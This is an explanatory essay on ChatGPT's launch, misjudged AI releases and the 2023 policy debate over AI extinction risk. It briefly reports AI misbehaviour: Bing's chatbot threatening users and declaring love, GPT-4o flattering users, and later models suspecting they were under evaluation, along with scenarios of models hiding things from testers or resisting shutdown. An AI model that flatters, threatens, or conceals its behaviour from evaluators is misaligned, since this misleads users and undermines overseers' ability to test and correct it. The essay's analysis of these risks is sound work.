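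The Verge's *Inside the launch — and future — of ChatGPT* (2024) describes an argument among colleagues over what to release and when. Some wanted a narrower tool for meetings, writing or coding. Others wanted to wait for GPT-4, a much stronger model already in development. John Schulman, a cofounder, argued for releasing a general chatbot early, and Altman agreed. Schulman made the final decision with two weeks of November left, and the team canceled its Thanksgiving plans to test the system's security. The night before the launch, chief scientist Ilya Sutskever asked the model ten hard questions. Mark Chen, now OpenAI's chief research officer, recalled on the company's podcast, OpenAI (2025), that perhaps five of the answers were acceptable.

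The best-known details of ChatGPT's launch come from a November 2023 Atlantic article by Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel, excerpted in Willison (2023). They reported that many OpenAI employees, including some in safety roles, did not realize ChatGPT had launched. According to one employee, others had started a betting pool on how many people would use ChatGPT in its first week, and the highest guess was 100,000. Hao also covered OpenAI's history in her book *Empire of AI* (2025), but the book and the article are not independent sources because she reported both.

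The Verge gives a different account, in which employees guessed in a poll on Slack, the office messaging service, and most answers fell between 10,000 and 50,000. Someone then suggested a million, and others replied that this was wildly optimistic. The two accounts may describe separate contests, or one that people remembered differently. If The Verge is right, an OpenAI employee named roughly the correct figure before the launch, and colleagues dismissed it.

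Accounts of the safety testing may also conflict. In *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built* (Heaven, 2023), an oral history for MIT Technology Review, Jan Leike, who led the team working on making models do what users want, said that "everybody at OpenAI" had sat down and tried to break the model. That may not be literally true if some safety staff were unaware of the launch, although they could have tested the model without knowing the date.

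Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT, remembered thinking on the first day that the dashboard was broken, on the second that Japanese Reddit users had discovered the site, on the third that the craze would die off, and on the fourth that it would change the world. Altman said at OpenAI's Christmas party that interest would fade. In January 2023 he said he would have expected about "one order of magnitude less of everything." OpenAI was still forecasting only $1 billion in revenue for 2024, according to documents Kahn saw that month. By the end of 2024, The Verge was describing ChatGPT as a $4 billion business.

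### Why the people who built it guessed low

Brockman later called the episode his "prediction error" in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*. GPT-4 had finished training around August 2022, but ChatGPT ran on the older GPT-3.5, and Brockman said that once the staff have a new model, they see only flaws in the previous one. He saw the launch mainly as a chance to get the servers working before GPT-4 came out in March 2023. Teo's *ChatGPT just turned one* reports that Brockman wrote on ChatGPT's first anniversary that the team had expected the real excitement to come with GPT-4.

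The staff also judged the model by its capabilities, which had barely changed. Schulman told Heaven that, on standard benchmarks, ChatGPT's raw abilities did not differ much from those of the models already on sale to developers. But the benchmarks did not measure how much easier ChatGPT was to use. Writing a good prompt for GPT-3 took practice, whereas a ChatGPT user could ask a question, complain about the answer and get another one.

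The precedents were also discouraging. OpenAI had demonstrated a chatbot at a Microsoft conference earlier in 2022 and got almost no reaction. The team considered chatbots a minor area with no successful examples, and its own testers seemed to confirm this. Turley emailed about 50 friends and relatives who had the prototype, and only around one in ten used it every day. Brockman recalled that OpenAI had to pay some 200 testers. However, two of the friends, both company founders, were talking to the chatbot for 12 to 16 hours a day. The team later decided that this had shown its potential, though many failed products have also had a few devoted testers.

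On that evidence, a central guess below 100,000 was reasonable, but the estimate should have allowed for a much higher number, because nobody had ever offered the public a free, general-purpose chatbot of this quality and the few comparison cases were poor.

The low forecast affected the safety review. Sandhini Agarwal, who worked on policy at OpenAI, said that the team "didn't think of this model as a completely new risk," since the unwanted outputs they found were all things GPT-3.5 already produced. That was a fair judgment about a single conversation, but bad outcomes increase in proportion to the number of conversations, which OpenAI had underestimated. At the same rate of use per person, an audience of 100 million produces a thousand times as many failures as one of 100,000. ChatGPT may have reached 100 million people in two months. Teo cites the analytics firm Similarweb's estimate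 of more than 100 million visitors, while The Verge reports more than 30 million users.

OpenAI had used waiting lists for GPT-3 and for its image generator DALL-E 2, and as a similar precaution it could have capped ChatGPT at 100,000 accounts. Its staff did not expect to reach that number, so by their own forecasts a cap would have had almost no downside. But ChatGPT became the most successful software launch in years, and a cap would have prevented much of that success, so the company has had little reason to regret not setting one.

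### Other releases, and errors in the other direction

| Episode | What the developer expected | What happened | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, OpenAI, February 2019 | Mass-produced fake news, impersonation and spam | No strong evidence of misuse in nine months | Larger versions in May and August, the full model in November |
| LaMDA, Google, 2021 to 2022 | Damage to its reputation if it released a chatbot that made things up | OpenAI released one first and threatened Google's search business | Emergency within about three weeks, a rival chatbot announced after ten |
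| Galactica, Meta, November 2022 | A helpful assistant for scientists | Fluent, false research | Demonstration withdrawn after three days |
| ChatGPT, OpenAI, November 2022 | At most about 100,000 users in the first week | More than a million in five days | Months of work to keep the site running |
| Bing's chatbot, Microsoft, February 2023 | Conversational help with searches | Threats and declarations of love in long conversations | Limits on conversation length after ten days |
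| GPT-4o update, OpenAI, April 2025 | A more pleasant and useful personality | Extravagant flattery | Withdrawal began within about four days |
| Removal of GPT-4o, OpenAI, August 2025 | A simpler product | Protest and grief from attached users | Return for paying users within days |

GPT-2 is the clearest case of a developer overestimating harm. OpenAI announced the model in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) but released only a small version, citing the danger of "deceptive, biased, or abusive language at scale." The company said it was unsure of the decision and called it an experiment. It knew other researchers could reproduce the model and hoped to gain some time for discussion.

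OpenAI used the following months to collect evidence. Researchers at Cornell asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text, and the full model scored 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the next largest. A center at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda for four ideologies. But when OpenAI released the full version in November 2019, it reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". Withholding the model may have helped, though probably not much. By the release, according to CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, several groups had replicated GPT-2 in whole or in part. One independent researcher, Connor Leahy, had planned to publish his copy in defiance of OpenAI but changed his mind after talking to the company.

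Jack Clark, who had been OpenAI's policy director and coauthored the GPT-2 announcement before cofounding Anthropic, looked back on the decision five years later in *Import AI 375* (2024). He thought the team had named the right misuses but been wrong about when they would arrive and how much damage they would do. The team had asked what an "evil OpenAI" would do with the model, but hardly anyone outside the leading labs had comparable skills. Misuse became common only after simple interfaces appeared, and the most disruptive use turned out to be low-grade text written to make money online, which the team had not listed. OpenAI made much the same mistake in 2019 and 2022, overlooking how much depends on ease of use. It expected too much harm from GPT-2, which was awkward to use, and then underestimated demand for ChatGPT because it overlooked how much easier that was to use.

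GPT-2 was a false alarm, but OpenAI may not have overreacted. Its caution delayed one model by nine months and caused some ill will among researchers who saw a publicity stunt. Clark thinks the harm was greater, because withholding the model provoked people into copying it. He also doubts that such controls can last, because by his rough estimate training GPT-2 cost about $50,000 in 2019 and $250 in 2024.

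Google was cautious for longer. It had announced LaMDA, a conversational model, in 2021 but had not released it to the public as a general chatbot. In December 2022, CNBC reported that Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI research, had told employees that a company of Google's size had more to lose from false answers than a startup did. Google also had a commercial motive for caution. A source in the New York Times report by Grant and Metz pointed out that people who get a perfect answer do not click on advertisements.

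The same report described how Google reversed itself after ChatGPT. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, upended the work of numerous groups, and managers reassigned staff from research, Trust and Safety, and other departments to develop new AI products. By January 2023, Google planned to unveil more than 20 new AI products that year, according to a New York Times article reprinted by the Deccan Herald. The Decoder, citing Bloomberg, reported an order to add generative AI within months to every major Google service with more than a billion users.

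Google was right to fear for its reputation. In February 2023 its new chatbot, Bard, made a factual error about a space telescope in a promotional demonstration, and Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost about $100 billion in market value in a day. But Google had misjudged how forgiving the public would be of other companies' chatbots. Its late start did not ruin it, and in December 2025 Altman declared a "code red" of his own over competition from Google's Gemini models (Fortune, 2025).

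Meta's Galactica, a language model trained on scientific papers, got a harsher reception than ChatGPT for a similar flaw. Meta offered it to researchers as a tool for summarizing literature and writing articles. Users quickly got it to produce authoritative-sounding nonsense, and Meta took the public demonstration down two weeks before ChatGPT's launch. ChatGPT also made things up, which Schulman said had been the team's biggest concern. But OpenAI had presented its chatbot as an unfinished experiment for anyone to play with, while Meta had promised scientists something they could use in their work. Both companies knew their models fabricated facts, but this didn't let either of them predict how people would react.

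Microsoft built a version of GPT-4 into its search engine, Bing, and opened it to people on a waiting list on February 7, 2023. In a two-hour conversation, the chatbot told New York Times columnist Kevin Roose that it loved him and that he should leave his wife. It also threatened other users. Microsoft said that very long sessions could confuse the model and that the company had not fully envisioned people using it for entertainment. On February 17, Microsoft limited conversations to five exchanges. But in November 2022, a user in India, where Microsoft had been testing an earlier version, had complained on the company's support forum about a rude and hostile Bing chatbot.

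The GPT-4o update of April 2025 followed a similar course. GPT-4o was then ChatGPT's standard model, and the update made it flatter people relentlessly. In one widely shared exchange, it congratulated a user who said they had given up medication. Chen explained on the podcast that OpenAI trains its models partly on signals such as a user's "thumbs up," and that a model learns to please if these signals are badly balanced. He thought OpenAI had caught the problem fairly early, after a small fraction of heavy users flagged it. But OpenAI acknowledged in a written account in May 2025 that expert testers had said before release that the model felt slightly off. The company had no specific test for sycophancy, and it released the update after seeing good results from user trials.

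That August OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from the menus of most ChatGPT users on the same day. Some wrote on Reddit that they had lost their only friend. Turley told Heath, in *The head of ChatGPT on AI attachment, ads, and what's next*, that taking the old model away at once had been "a miss" and that he was surprised by how strongly people felt about one particular model. OpenAI had wanted to choose models for users because most found the list confusing, not because it wanted to cut costs. It had kept the old models for subscribers paying $200 a month without realizing how many devoted users were on cheaper plans. Altman said at the time that OpenAI had been tracking attachment closely for about a year, yet the company removed the model without notice. Overall usage kept growing during the protest, so OpenAI would not have seen it on its dashboards.

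### Can gradual release find what nobody can predict?

OpenAI usually replies to such criticism that nobody can foresee everything a model will do once millions of people use it, so a developer should release early, watch closely and fix what goes wrong. "If you need to revert something, that's fine," Chen said. The company calls this approach iterative deployment, and it developed from the staged release of GPT-2. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI's report on that experiment, defended staged release as a way to leave time between versions to analyze risks and benefits.

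ChatGPT is the best evidence for this view. Months of testing, 200 paid testers and Sutskever's ten questions all failed to show that people would want it, and a few more weeks of testing would hardly have helped. Leike argued that the real safety problems are very hard to anticipate, but that developers should still deal with those they do anticipate.

Several of the other problems, however, had been anticipated. Expert testers had sensed that something was wrong with the GPT-4o update, a user had complained about Bing, and OpenAI was already following users' attachment to its models. In these cases, the developer could have learned about the problem by taking someone's report more seriously, instead of finding out from the public. Iterative deployment can become an excuse for not acting on such reports, because a company that expects to fix things later has less reason to delay a launch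 over one tester's unease.

ChatGPT's release was only partly gradual. OpenAI put out a weaker model before a stronger one, but it offered the weaker one to everybody at once. Capital Brief wrote that the company had meant to drip-feed awareness of AI to the public but had produced a tsunami.

The size of the first audience makes a large difference. Suppose a release would do a certain amount of harm if everyone had it. The developer first gives it to a fraction *f* of the eventual users, and there is a probability *d* that this trial reveals the harm in time to cancel the rest. The expected share of the harm that still occurs is

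*f* + (1 − *d*)(1 − *f*).

If the trial covers 1% of users and has a 90% chance of revealing the problem, about 11% of the harm remains. If everyone gets the release on the first day, the trial prevents nothing, though a quick withdrawal can still shorten the damage. Microsoft's waiting list kept the share of users with early access fairly small, and Bing's threatening messages came to light while most people still had no access.

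The trial also does little when harm develops slowly. Flattery is visible in a single reply, but dependence on a chatbot may take months to form, and by then the developer has usually released the model to everyone. If *d* is 10% instead of 90%, about 90% of the harm remains. For some kinds of harm, a small trial is as dangerous as a full release. If a model can explain how to make a biological weapon, one malicious user in the first 1% may be enough to cause the harm.

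Some effects of a release persist after the developer withdraws the product. OpenAI could not have recalled GPT-2 after publishing the model's weights (its trained parameters), because anyone could keep a copy. It sensibly staged the release to leave that irreversible step until last, and said in August 2019 that misuse of the version then available, or a partner's findings, could change its plans. OpenAI could have shut down the ChatGPT website in December 2022, but that would not have sent Google's safety staff back to their old jobs or slowed the race that had begun.

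Individual users can also suffer permanent harm. In 2025 OpenAI let people make shared conversations discoverable through Google, and some seem to have ticked the box without understanding it. OpenAI ended the experiment, but that could not restore the privacy of any intimate conversation that a stranger had already read. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide that April, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him over months of conversations. OpenAI has denied responsibility. ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users by that August, so a failure that affected one in 10,000 of them would have reached 70,000 people.

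OpenAI held GPT-4 back for about six months after training because, as Brockman recalled, the staff saw immediately that it would change the world. They didn't feel that way about GPT-3.5, so ChatGPT, which was built on it and changed public life more than any other release, got two weeks of final preparation before a holiday.

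## The turn of governments toward extinction risk in 2023, and whether it was an overreaction

In 2016 the White House wrote that long-term worries about superintelligent machines should have little effect on policy. On November 1, 2023, representatives of 28 countries, including the United States and China, met at Bletchley Park in England and endorsed a declaration that the most capable AI models might do "serious, even catastrophic, harm." Many researchers thought governments were overreacting. Some considered the evidence too thin, some expected the fears to look foolish within a few years, and some believed that talk of extinction distracted from harm AI was already doing. Any one of these complaints could be right even if the others are wrong. The measures governments took in 2023 were also much milder than politicians' statements.

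### From an open letter to Bletchley Park

OpenAI released GPT-4 on March 14, 2023. The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter dated March 22, called on all labs to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the labs refused. It also called for regulators dedicated to AI, tracking of large pools of computing power, watermarks on synthetic media, audits, liability for harm and public money for safety research. The signatories included Elon Musk and, according to Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*, Yoshua Bengio. No major lab agreed to pause. Altman said in April that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 yet, and Google announced in May that it was training a new model, Gemini.

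On March 29 the UK Government published a white paper on AI regulation. It gave existential risks from AGI as an example of the "high impact but low probability" risks that a new central team would monitor. The government also promised horizon scanning, which the National AI Strategy had said would be in place by March 2022. But regulators would at first apply the government's principles without any new legal duty to do so, and the government warned that giving too much responsibility to companies that develop foundation models "would hamper innovation." Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher, welcomed the central team and the suggestion that developers might have to report their largest models, in comments quoted by the university's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk.

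The tone changed in May. On May 16, Altman told a Senate subcommittee that "if this technology goes wrong, it can go quite wrong," as CBS News' *Father of ChatGPT* reported. He proposed an agency that could grant and revoke licenses for the most powerful systems, according to Cheddar, and he wanted it to block models that could copy themselves. On May 24, British prime minister Rishi Sunak met Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. By May 30, all three executives had signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war as "a global priority." Hundreds of others signed it, including Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, who had just left Google so he could speak freely. That July, YouGov put the same sentence to 1,001 American voters for an advocacy group,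 and 70% agreed, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026).

Politicians took up the language quickly. Sunak's government invoked the existential danger when it announced the summit on June 7. On July 21, seven American companies gave the White House voluntary commitments on safety. In September, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, quoted the extinction statement to the European Parliament. Sunak said in a speech on October 26 that in the most extreme case humanity might lose control of AI completely, but he also told people not to lose sleep over it and said that Britain would not rush to regulate.

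President Biden signed *Executive Order 14110* (2023) on October 30, and the Bletchley summit opened two days later. Britain and the United States both announced safety institutes that week, where government researchers would test advanced models. The British institute was the world's first government-backed body of its kind, according to the UK Government's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*.

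In Brussels, negotiators were still arguing about general-purpose models, which the 2021 draft of the AI Act had overlooked. The European Parliament voted in June 2023 to put duties on the makers of foundation models. In November, France, Germany and Italy objected and proposed codes of conduct instead, partly because they worried that the duties would hurt young companies such as France's Mistral and Germany's Aleph Alpha. On December 8, negotiators agreed on light duties for all general-purpose models and heavier ones for those that posed "systemic risk." Fear of extinction was only one of their reasons. Publishers also wanted to know whose work developers had used for training, and small companies did not want to be responsible for defects in a model they had bought.

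### What the measures required and cost

| Measure | Legal force | What frontier labs had to do | Known cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| US voluntary commitments, July 2023 | None | Test models before release, protect their weights, share safety information, develop ways to mark AI-generated content | The companies' own staff time |
| Executive Order 14110, October 2023 | Binding until January 2025 | Report training plans, security for model weights and safety test results | About 5,000 hours a year for all companies together |
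| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | None | Nothing | A two-day summit |
| UK AI Safety Institute, November 2023 | No power to demand access to models | Cooperate voluntarily | £100 million in initial public funding |
| US AI Safety Institute, November 2023 | No power to demand access to models | Cooperate voluntarily | Up to $10 million in its first budget from Congress |
| EU rules on general-purpose models, agreed December 2023 | Binding from August 2025 | Document all models and summarize training data; for the largest, also test them, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents | Compliance staff, and fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover |

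*Executive Order 14110* was the strongest American measure, and most of it had little to do with frontier labs. *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*, its entry in the AGORA database of AI policy documents, classifies the order as applying mainly to government rather than the private sector. The first of Biden's eight principles was safety and security, and others dealt with workers, civil rights, consumers and privacy. Much of the text sets deadlines for federal agencies, such as 270 days to write guidelines on safety testing and 180 days to evaluate how AI might help someone make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons.

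In the Federal Register text, the duties on developers rested on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law. They applied to models that could help amateurs make such weapons, enable powerful cyberattacks, or evade human control "through means of deception or obfuscation." That phrase and a requirement to report any tests for self-replication were the closest the binding rules came to the scenario in the extinction statement. A company had to tell the government how its model had done in safety tests, but the model did not have to pass them. Until officials wrote a better definition, the duty covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, roughly five times what outsiders estimated for GPT-4. It therefore probably applied to no model then on the market. The Commerce Department later estimated that companies would spend a total of about 5,000 hours a year on the reports, the work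 of two or three full-time employees.

No government ordered anyone to stop training a model in 2023, and no developer needed a license. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed a licensing system in September, but Congress never passed one. The European Union went furthest, with an act that lets the Commission require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, though the Commission could not use its enforcement powers until August 2026. The American institute's first budget was about $10 million, a thousandth of what Microsoft had reportedly agreed to invest in OpenAI that January.

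### The critics' case

Nature published the best-known objection in June 2023, in an editorial headlined "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today." Its editors argued that portraying AI as an all-powerful machine encourages countries to race for it, which attracts investment and weakens the case for regulating the industry. They argued that it also lets a homogeneous group of executives and technologists dominate the discussion. Meanwhile, they wrote, authoritarian states were using facial recognition to track and oppress people, and biased systems could deny people welfare payments, medical care or asylum. In May, Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), two professors at the Oxford Internet Institute, had argued that experts had been warning about such harms for years and that Hinton's fears were "sci-fi dressed up as science".

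Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) responded to the extinction statement on the day it came out, in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* They argued that if the signatories believed existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, the executives among them should shut down their data centers and hand everything over to governments. If the signatories believed the danger was still some way off and depended on an unpredictable scientific advance, more urgent problems should come first. Lazar and colleagues added that a malicious person with AI's help would probably be able to do whatever a rogue AI might do, and much earlier.

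Their argument about misuse is persuasive, and Biden's order reflected it, since most of the dangers the order defined involve people using models as weapons. The dilemma is weaker because it leaves out people who think the danger may be ten years away and that building a competent regulator takes almost as long. They have good reason to start early without shutting anything down. Several frontier lab staff told British officials in 2023 that they thought some form of AGI was possible within five to ten years.

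Yann LeCun, chief AI scientist at Meta, told the Financial Times in October 2023 that the debate was premature until someone had a design for a system that could learn as well as a cat. He accused the leaders of rival labs of seeking "regulatory capture," meaning rules that would protect them from competitors. He also argued that language models lacked any real understanding of the physical world and could not plan, so making them larger would not produce a dangerous agent. This was a respectable position in 2023, but it was a forecast about research that had already surprised its critics, and LeCun was more confident in it than the record of such forecasts justified.

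Altman's proposal gave some support to the accusation of capture, because an established company with lawyers can get a license more easily than a new one can. The British government's own scientists observed that frontier companies had an incentive to maintain interest in their technology, because investors respond to how powerful a model seems. But the rules governments adopted were a poor barrier to entry. The American order and the European act placed their heaviest duties on the developers of the largest models, which were the leading companies. TIME reported in June 2023 that OpenAI had lobbied European officials to weaken their act and had argued that general-purpose systems should not count as high-risk. Many academics with no AI product to protect also signed the extinction statement.

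Politico reported in October 2023 that Open Philanthropy, a foundation financed mainly by the Facebook cofounder Dustin Moskovitz, was funding an organization that paid the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. In December it reported that the RAND Corporation, which had received more than $15 million from the foundation that year, had helped draft Biden's order. Outside bodies have placed science fellows in Congress since 1973, and Politico found that Google, Microsoft and other technology companies were helping to pay for a separate group of AI fellows. The funding probably explains some of the attention that catastrophic risk received in Washington. But it doesn't show that the resulting measures were wrong, because the merits of a rule that makes companies report their safety tests don't depend on who funded the researcher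 who proposed it.

### Can officials use probabilities that nobody can check?

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued against basing policy on estimates of extinction risk. Narayanan had also helped to write the reply to the extinction statement. They pointed out that insurers can estimate the chance of a car accident from past accidents, but extinction by AI has no comparable set of past cases. Astronomers can calculate the risk from asteroids using physics and a record of smaller impacts, but nobody has an equivalent theory of technological progress. Forecasters must therefore rely on their own judgment, which Narayanan and Kapoor argued a policymaker cannot explain to the people whose freedom a policy restricts.

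Narayanan and Kapoor worked out mathematically why a good track record doesn't help much. Suppose two forecasters know the true probability of every event they predict, and those probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. One always reports the true probability. The other does the same but never goes below 1%, and so exaggerates a one-in-a-million risk ten-thousandfold. If *ε* is that 1% floor, their forecasts differ only on the small share of events with probabilities below *ε*, and under a standard scoring rule their average scores differ by roughly *ε*². Random variation in an average of *N* scores is about √(0.1/*N*), so detecting the difference would take on the order of 1/*ε*⁴ forecasts, or a hundred million. No one will ever make that many, so a forecaster who greatly exaggerates rare disasters can look as good as one who doesn't.

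The same calculation doesn't support people who are sure the risk is tiny, because their track records can't show that they are right either. A reader commented below the essay that the uncertainty applies to both sides, and asked how Narayanan and Kapoor could be confident that restricting AI development would make the danger worse. Their answer is that whoever wants to restrict other people's freedom carries the burden of proof. They accept policies that would help even if the risk of extinction were negligible. Reporting rules and public testing of models arguably qualify, since both also help detect whether models can assist with cyberattacks and biological weapons. The essay is a strong argument against banning open models or halting AI development mainly on the basis of someone's 10% estimate, but a much weaker one against what governments did in 2023.

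The philosopher Huw Price put the burden of proof on those who dismissed the danger. He and a coauthor answered Nature's editors in July 2023 in *Nature and the Machines* (Price and Connelly, 2023), and he developed the argument in *Big bang, low bar* (Price, 2024). He argued that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the more improbable it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. A hospital emergency room accepts many false alarms about heart attacks because missing a real one is so dangerous. For a technology that might threaten the species, Price suggested commercial aviation as a very crude standard. With about 100,000 flights a day and perhaps three serious accidents a year, the risk is roughly one in 10 million per flight. He thought that anyone who dismissed the danger needed to be at least that sure of being right, and that Nature's editors could not possibly have had the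 expertise to be so sure.

Price anticipated the objection that his principle would justify any precaution against a sufficiently terrible scenario, however unlikely. He replied that the probabilities experts were giving for AI catastrophe were far from tiny. They were, but Narayanan and Kapoor consider those probabilities guesses. His principle also sets the bar only for taking a risk seriously, which is the first step toward doing something about it. NASA's managers could have responded to the warning about the Challenger's O-rings by waiting for warmer weather, but nobody in 2023 knew of a response to AI risk that was as simple and as certain to work.

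### The evidence of 2023

The UK Government's *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)*, a discussion paper for the Bletchley summit, gave a fair summary of expert opinion at the time. The Government Office for Science consulted more than 50 experts between April and September 2023. It concluded that there was "insufficient evidence to rule out" an existential threat from future models, but noted that many experts considered one highly unlikely. To pose such a threat, a model would have to gain control of important systems, such as weapons or finance, and be able to defeat attempts to correct it or switch it off. The models of 2023 were far from capable of this. The paper noted that AutoGPT, an early program for giving a language model long tasks, "frequently gets stuck on a loop."

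"Insufficient evidence to rule out" is a weak finding by itself, because it also applies to far-fetched risks, but other findings in the paper made AI a more serious matter. Companies with billions of dollars had announced that they were trying to build AGI, and their next models would use about ten times as much computing power. Performance had improved steadily with scale, but nobody could predict which new abilities would appear, and there were no agreed tests for the most dangerous ones. Experts' dates for the first AGI ranged from 2025 to 2070 to never. When knowledgeable people disagree that widely, and those with the best information also have a commercial interest, a government has a good reason to hire engineers and investigate for itself. The UK Government paper's list of possible precautions included reports on large training runs and mandatory safety assessments.

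The best-documented estimates of AI extinction risk from this period come from a forecasting tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute held in late 2022. Narayanan and Kapoor describe it as the most elaborate exercise of its kind. AI experts gave a median probability of 3% that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. Superforecasters, who have unusually good records on political and economic questions, gave 0.38%. A quarter of the AI experts said 12% or more, and another quarter said 0.25% or less. The participants spent months trying to persuade each other, but few changed their minds.

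Officials should act on a threat when its probability *p* exceeds *C*/(*C* + *L*). Suppose extinction would do damage *V*, and a measure costing *C* would remove a share *r* of the risk. If the threat is real, the net loss averted, *L*, is then *rV* − *C*, and the rule simplifies to

*p* × *r* × *V* > *C*.

A large enough value of *V*, the loss, would justify any measure, so this calculation begins with a figure that is much too low, $100 trillion, which is about one year of the world's economic output in 2023. A measure that costs *C* is worthwhile if it removes at least a share *C*/(*pV*) of the risk, where *p* is the probability of the loss.

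| Cost of the measure | If *p* is 3% | If *p* is 0.38% | If *p* is 0.0038% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $125 million, about the initial funding of the UK institute | 0.004% | 0.03% | 3% |
| $100 billion, an illustrative cost for a six-month pause | 3% | 26% | Impossible |
| $5 trillion, an illustrative cost for a long halt | Impossible | Impossible | Impossible |

The last column divides the superforecasters' estimate by 100, in case even they overestimated the risk. The British institute looks like a good investment at either of the tournament's medians. At the lowest probability, it would have to remove 3% of the risk to be worth its cost. That is optimistic for one testing laboratory, but its work on cyberattacks and biological weapons would have some value regardless.

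A six-month pause is harder to defend on these numbers. The estimates cover the risk through 2100, and a pause in 2023 would have affected only a little of it unless the labs had used the time to agree on lasting safety rules. The results change completely with a more realistic value for *V*. If extinction is a hundred times worse than the loss of a year's output, even the long halt is worth its cost at the superforecasters' 0.38%, provided it removes at least 13% of the risk. That sensitivity is a good reason to distrust the calculation for drastic measures, because the result depends on a value nobody can agree on and on an *r* that could even be negative if a halt moved development to less careful companies. The answer for the inexpensive measures is the same under almost any assumptions.

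The American reporting rules and the British testing institute were not an overreaction on the evidence available in 2023, and were probably too small. The European rules cost more, but they also covered copyright and the problems of small companies that build on other people's models. The politicians' language is easier to criticize. Sunak told the public that experts put AI in the same class as nuclear war and then declined to regulate it, which makes sense only if he thought extinction was very unlikely. He came close to saying so but gave no number.

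### What happened after 2023

Humanity's survival since 2023 is almost no evidence about whether the extinction forecasts were reasonable, because both the worried and the unworried expected the world to survive the next three years. If the AI experts' 3% chance of extinction by 2100 were spread evenly over the years, the chance in any one year would be about 0.04%.

The pause letter covered a specific period, so it is easier to check. No company released a model that clearly surpassed GPT-4 in the six months after the letter, and GPT-4 caused no catastrophe. As a defense against the next model, the pause would have been a false alarm. But its supporters had mainly wanted time to write shared safety rules, and the labs each wrote their own policies while development continued.

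The American measures had little time to show results. Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025, as CounselStack records, and told officials to review everything done under it. The order had been in force for less than 15 months, and training runs above its threshold were just beginning. The two safety institutes survived under new names. Some of what people had described in 2023 came closer to happening. In one of the discussion paper's scenarios for 2030, evaluators cannot tell whether a model has recognized a test and is hiding something. By 2026, British government testers were encountering models that suspected they were being evaluated. The incidents of summer 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic paused training, also fit the signatories' worries about control better than LeCun's view that the subject was premature.

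The later record does not support the charge that governments did too much in 2023. Officials who wanted to test a model in 2026 needed staff who had spent years learning how, and the £100 million institute had them. Concluding that the signatories had been right all along would still be hindsight bias, because many of them had expected trouble sooner and the incidents of 2026 did not cause deaths on the scale they had warned about.

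### Did extinction crowd out other harms?

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Hoes and Gilardi, two political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested the distraction claim in three online experiments between February and June 2024. They registered their hypotheses in advance and recruited 10,800 participants through Prolific, which pays people to take part in research. The first experiment included 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

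In each study, one group read five news headlines, with their opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second group read about immediate harms, a third read about AI's benefits, and a control group read no headlines. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times to keep differences in tone from affecting the results. Participants in the first study then rated statements about what AI was capable of causing. Those in the second rated how likely various outcomes were within ten years and how significant their impact would be. The third study repeated both sets of questions.

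The extinction headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause an existential catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. Concern about immediate harms did not consistently fall. It rose by 0.18 points in the first study and 0.12 in the third, though the increase in the third may have been chance. The main evidence for distraction came from the second study, in which people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. This result just missed the usual standard of significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of hypotheses they were testing, and it did not recur in the larger third study. In that study, participants considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones whichever headlines they had seen.

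These are large experiments, and the third was a serious attempt to overturn the earlier results. However, they measure only what people say right after reading a few headlines, which may differ from the effect of months of news coverage. The participants were paid volunteers, balanced for gender and ideology, rather than a random sample of the public. They also rated each danger separately, so they could raise one score without lowering another. A minister with one bill to put before parliament, or an editor with one front page, has to choose, and Nature's editors had been writing mainly about governments. The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) therefore treats the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals, and regards the effect on political agendas, funding and regulators' attention as an open question.

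Extinction may not even draw much public attention compared with other concerns about AI. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), some of whom work for groups that campaign on AI, found that messages about extinction had not led to sustained public action, while concern rose when people heard about jobs, relationships and mental health. In 2023, 70% of American voters agreed with the extinction statement, but most took no further action.

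Defenders of the 2023 agenda often reply that the two kinds of work overlap. *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, by Brauner and Chan, argued in TIME that August that addressing AI's current problems could help prevent extinction. The British government's scientists agreed that dealing with today's risks was good preparation for some future ones, and added that concentrating on unpredictable dangers at the expense of clear ones "would be inefficient." The two do overlap in audits, incident reports and research into why models behave as they do, but the overlap is small when a biased system wrongly refuses someone a welfare payment, because that person needs a right of appeal more than a test for self-replication.

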